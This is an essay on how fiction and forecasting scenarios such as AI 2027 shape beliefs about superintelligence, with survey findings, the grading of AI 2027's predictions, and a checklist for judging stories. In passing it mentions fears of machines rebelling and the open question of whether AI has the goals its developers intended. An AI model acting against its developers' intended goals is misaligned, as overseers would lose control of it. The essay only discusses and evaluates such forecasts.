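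On average, stories have a small effect on beliefs. Kurt Braddock and James Price Dillard (2016) combined 37 results on beliefs, covering 7,376 people, and found a correlation of 0.17 between exposure to a narrative and agreement with it. If you randomly picked one person who had read a story and one who hadn't, there would be about a 60% chance that the reader agreed with it more, compared with 50% if the story had no effect. Their analysis included true stories as well as fiction. Experiments usually test a single story, so the analysis also can't show how decades of films about robots affect someone.

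Learning from fiction is often reasonable, because novelists usually get background facts right, such as the capital of Russia. But readers don't reliably distinguish these facts from what the author invented, and novelists invent nearly everything they write about superintelligence.

The Royal Society's 2018 report *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* found that popular stories focus on AI with a body, usually human in form, and go to extremes of utopia or disaster. Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal (2019) examined 300 works of fiction and non-fiction and sorted their themes into four hopes, each paired with a fear. For example, the hope of a life of ease is paired with the fear of becoming obsolete, and the hope of dominating others is paired with the fear that the machines will rebel.

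With Kate Coughlan they then surveyed 1,078 people in the UK. A quarter thought that AI meant robots, while 42% could give a plausible definition. Of the eight hopes and fears the survey described, only two, an easier life and a longer one, made people more excited than concerned. In an American survey, Karim Nader and colleagues (2022) found that people who thought entertainment showed AI realistically were more likely to imagine apocalyptic robots or emotional partners than surveillance tools or lost jobs. These findings don't prove that films caused the beliefs, since people who already fear robots may find such films more realistic. Both surveys also came before ChatGPT, and many people now have direct experience of AI.

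### Expecting a film and dismissing one

A person who expects superintelligence to resemble a film robot may conclude that it is far away because real robots still struggle with housework. Someone else may hear a chatbot describe its feelings, remember HAL 9000 from *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and conclude that superintelligence is close. Both are checking for features that served a film's story, but Bostrom's definition of superintelligence doesn't mention a body or feelings.

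The opposite mistake is to dismiss a claim because it sounds like science fiction. Appearing in stories doesn't make an event less likely. H. G. Wells wrote about "atomic bombs" in *The World Set Free* in 1914, and in 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed talk of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". The first atomic bomb exploded in 1945. Wells got the details wrong, since his bombs kept exploding for days. His one success also isn't a reason to trust novelists' predictions, because people remember his bombs and forget the thousands of fictional inventions that were never built.

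The recent record in AI does not support automatically dismissing imagined scenarios. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most, and that AI experts had underestimated it too. Mostly only the heads of AI companies had been too optimistic. Someone who assumed that what they promised within six months would take six to 18 months would have done fairly well. Todd also checked his own forecasts and found that he had expected slower progress than occurred.

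"That sounds like science fiction" can be the start of a good objection if the critic says which part of the forecast looks like a plot device. For example, a forecast in which a single genius stops the machine at the last minute deserves suspicion because the rescue looks like one. The critic then has to argue about whether one person could plausibly stop the machine at the last minute, rather than about the forecast's resemblance to a film.

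### What makes a scenario a forecast

A forecasting scenario also describes invented events in order, but it is meant as a guess about what will happen. The best-known one about superintelligence is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025). It follows an imaginary company, OpenBrain, whose systems take over its programming early in 2027 and reach superintelligence by the end of that year. The company races ahead in one ending and slows down in the other. The team based the scenario on trends, war games and comments from experts. They wrote it one period at a time until they reached an ending, then threw that version away and started again. They published their supporting research separately, with the assumptions behind the dates.

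Daniel Kokotajlo, *AI 2027*'s lead author, told Jasmine Sun that most fiction aims to entertain or to prove a point, whereas he was trying to predict. He also said Scott Alexander had rewritten the text several times to make it more engaging. Gary Marcus considers this a serious problem. In *The "AI 2027" Scenario*, he calls the scenario "a work of fiction, not a work of science" and argues that its persuasiveness comes from narrative technique, although he mostly approves of its aim of getting people to act. Inference Magazine's article *AI 2027* recommends reading the scenario as both a forecast and speculative fiction.

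One practical difference from a novel is that people can mark the predictions. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, compared it with what had happened:

| Prediction | AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 85%, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's yearly revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
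| First company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead over the nearest rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The group compared real progress with the scenario on each numerical prediction and estimated that, overall, reality was moving at about 65% of the predicted pace. The scenario was published in April 2025, and its rapid phase begins 21 months later, at the start of 2027. At 65% of the pace, those 21 months become about 32, so the rapid phase would begin at the end of 2027 and end in mid-2029 rather than December 2027. The group's own adjusted dates were somewhat later because it expected growth in computing power to slow.

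The 65% depends on choices the graders made. They averaged within each category first, because seven of the fifteen predictions were about computing power. A plain average of all fifteen gives 75%. On METR's 80% time horizon, progress was at 66% of the pace in the graph they originally shared. That graph contained an error, and progress was at 104% of the pace in a corrected version.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project repeated the exercise and put the pace at 70% to 90%, with 75% as a rough working figure. This may not mean that progress sped up, because the group had dropped some older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, which were among its worst misses. It also acknowledged that the scenario's Chinese government, which merges the country's AI projects in mid-2026, had no real counterpart, and that its largest numerical error was about how much attention the public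 would give AI.

According to a reply published by Second Thoughts, the poor score for how much AI speeds up research mostly reflects a revised estimate of the speedup that already existed in 2025. For example, forecasters might have thought AI made research 1.3 times as fast and predicted a rise to 1.5, then later decided that the true figure was 1.1 at the start and is 1.3 now. The speedup grew by the 0.2 they predicted, but measured from their original estimate of 1.3, it hasn't grown at all.

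By November people were drawing opposite conclusions about the same scenario. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used a METR investigation of Anthropic to estimate that AI was speeding up progress there by a factor of 1.7, which would put reality five months ahead of *AI 2027* on that measure. They now think AI will likely surpass human AI researchers in 2027. The estimate is uncertain, since METR thought Anthropic's overall progress might be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times its historical rate. Zvi Mowshowitz also points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic removed some key findings from the published report.

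Ramez Naam looked at everyday work instead. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he calculates from company data that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. By his estimate, *AI 2027* overstated the length of real tasks by a factor of more than 100, though he adds that its authors had said there might be a large gap between test tasks and real ones. Both findings may be right, because a company's rate of progress could double while its agents still failed at most long assignments. The scenario's critics and defenders can at least say how far off it was and on which measure, which nobody could do for *The Terminator*.

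Some of the claims in *AI 2027* can't be graded yet. A reader commenting on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* objected that nobody can grade the scenario's claims about whether the AI has the goals its developers intended until something goes wrong. The predictions for 2025 were also the easiest, since they mostly extended existing trends by a few months, so doing well on them is weak evidence for the later part, in which AI speeds up AI research. Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like* (2021), also calls for caution. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says it could pass for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the following years. That is impressive, but the blog belongs to Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and people would have paid less attention to a 2021 scenario that had turned out badly.

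### Arguments for and against scenarios

Writing a scenario makes its author fill in the steps between a cause and its supposed effect. Someone describing how AI soon automates research, for example, has to say who runs the experiments and where the chips come from, which can expose gaps that are easy to miss in the bare claim. In *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, the AI Futures Project recommends testing policy proposals this way and then asking what happens if an assumption fails, for example if a company's chief executive secretly wants to be a dictator. The group found an inconsistency in its own work when it tried to write a story in which the United States and China agree to pause AI development. The writer of such a story has to explain, among other things, how each country could check that the other had stopped.

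A detailed scenario also gives critics something specific to reject. In *My AI Predictions for 2027*, Lunt quotes Alexander's hope that readers would say "no, that's totally wrong" and write their own scenarios, then gives his own predictions.

The argument against using scenarios as evidence is that people tend to remember the one future they have read about. Brookings (2020) warned that policymakers who use fictional scenarios to think about AI can anchor on a particular story, accept its hidden assumptions, and generalise too quickly. For example, so many readers took the title of *AI 2027* as a firm date that its authors added a note in November 2025 to explain it. When the scenario came out, they thought 2027 was the most likely single year for AGI, but their median estimates were later. If 2027 has a 15% chance, more than any other year, and 60% of the probability falls after 2030,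 AGI will probably come after 2030 even though 2027 is the most likely year.

Writing several scenarios weakens the anchoring effect. For *AI Scenarios 2030*, the UK's Government Office for Science chose six important uncertainties about AI and combined them into five contrasting futures. It designed them for testing policies, so it left out possible UK government responses. Even with only two possible outcomes for each uncertainty, there would be 64 combinations, so the five futures are a selection and don't necessarily have a one-in-five chance each.

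### Questions to ask before a story counts

1. Did these events happen, or did somebody choose them? If somebody chose them, would the same story exist if the claim were false?
2. What is the claim once the characters and plot are gone, and what other evidence is there for it?
3. Which steps does the conclusion need? Estimate each of those given the earlier ones, multiply, and then look for other routes to the same ending.
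4. What would the dull version be, and is it more likely?
5. Does an objection amount to more than "that sounds like science fiction"?
6. If it is a forecasting scenario, did its authors give dates and numbers in advance, and do they say how likely the whole thing is?
7. Who graded the predictions, did they change the list or the baseline, and do the successes concern the part of the scenario that matters here?
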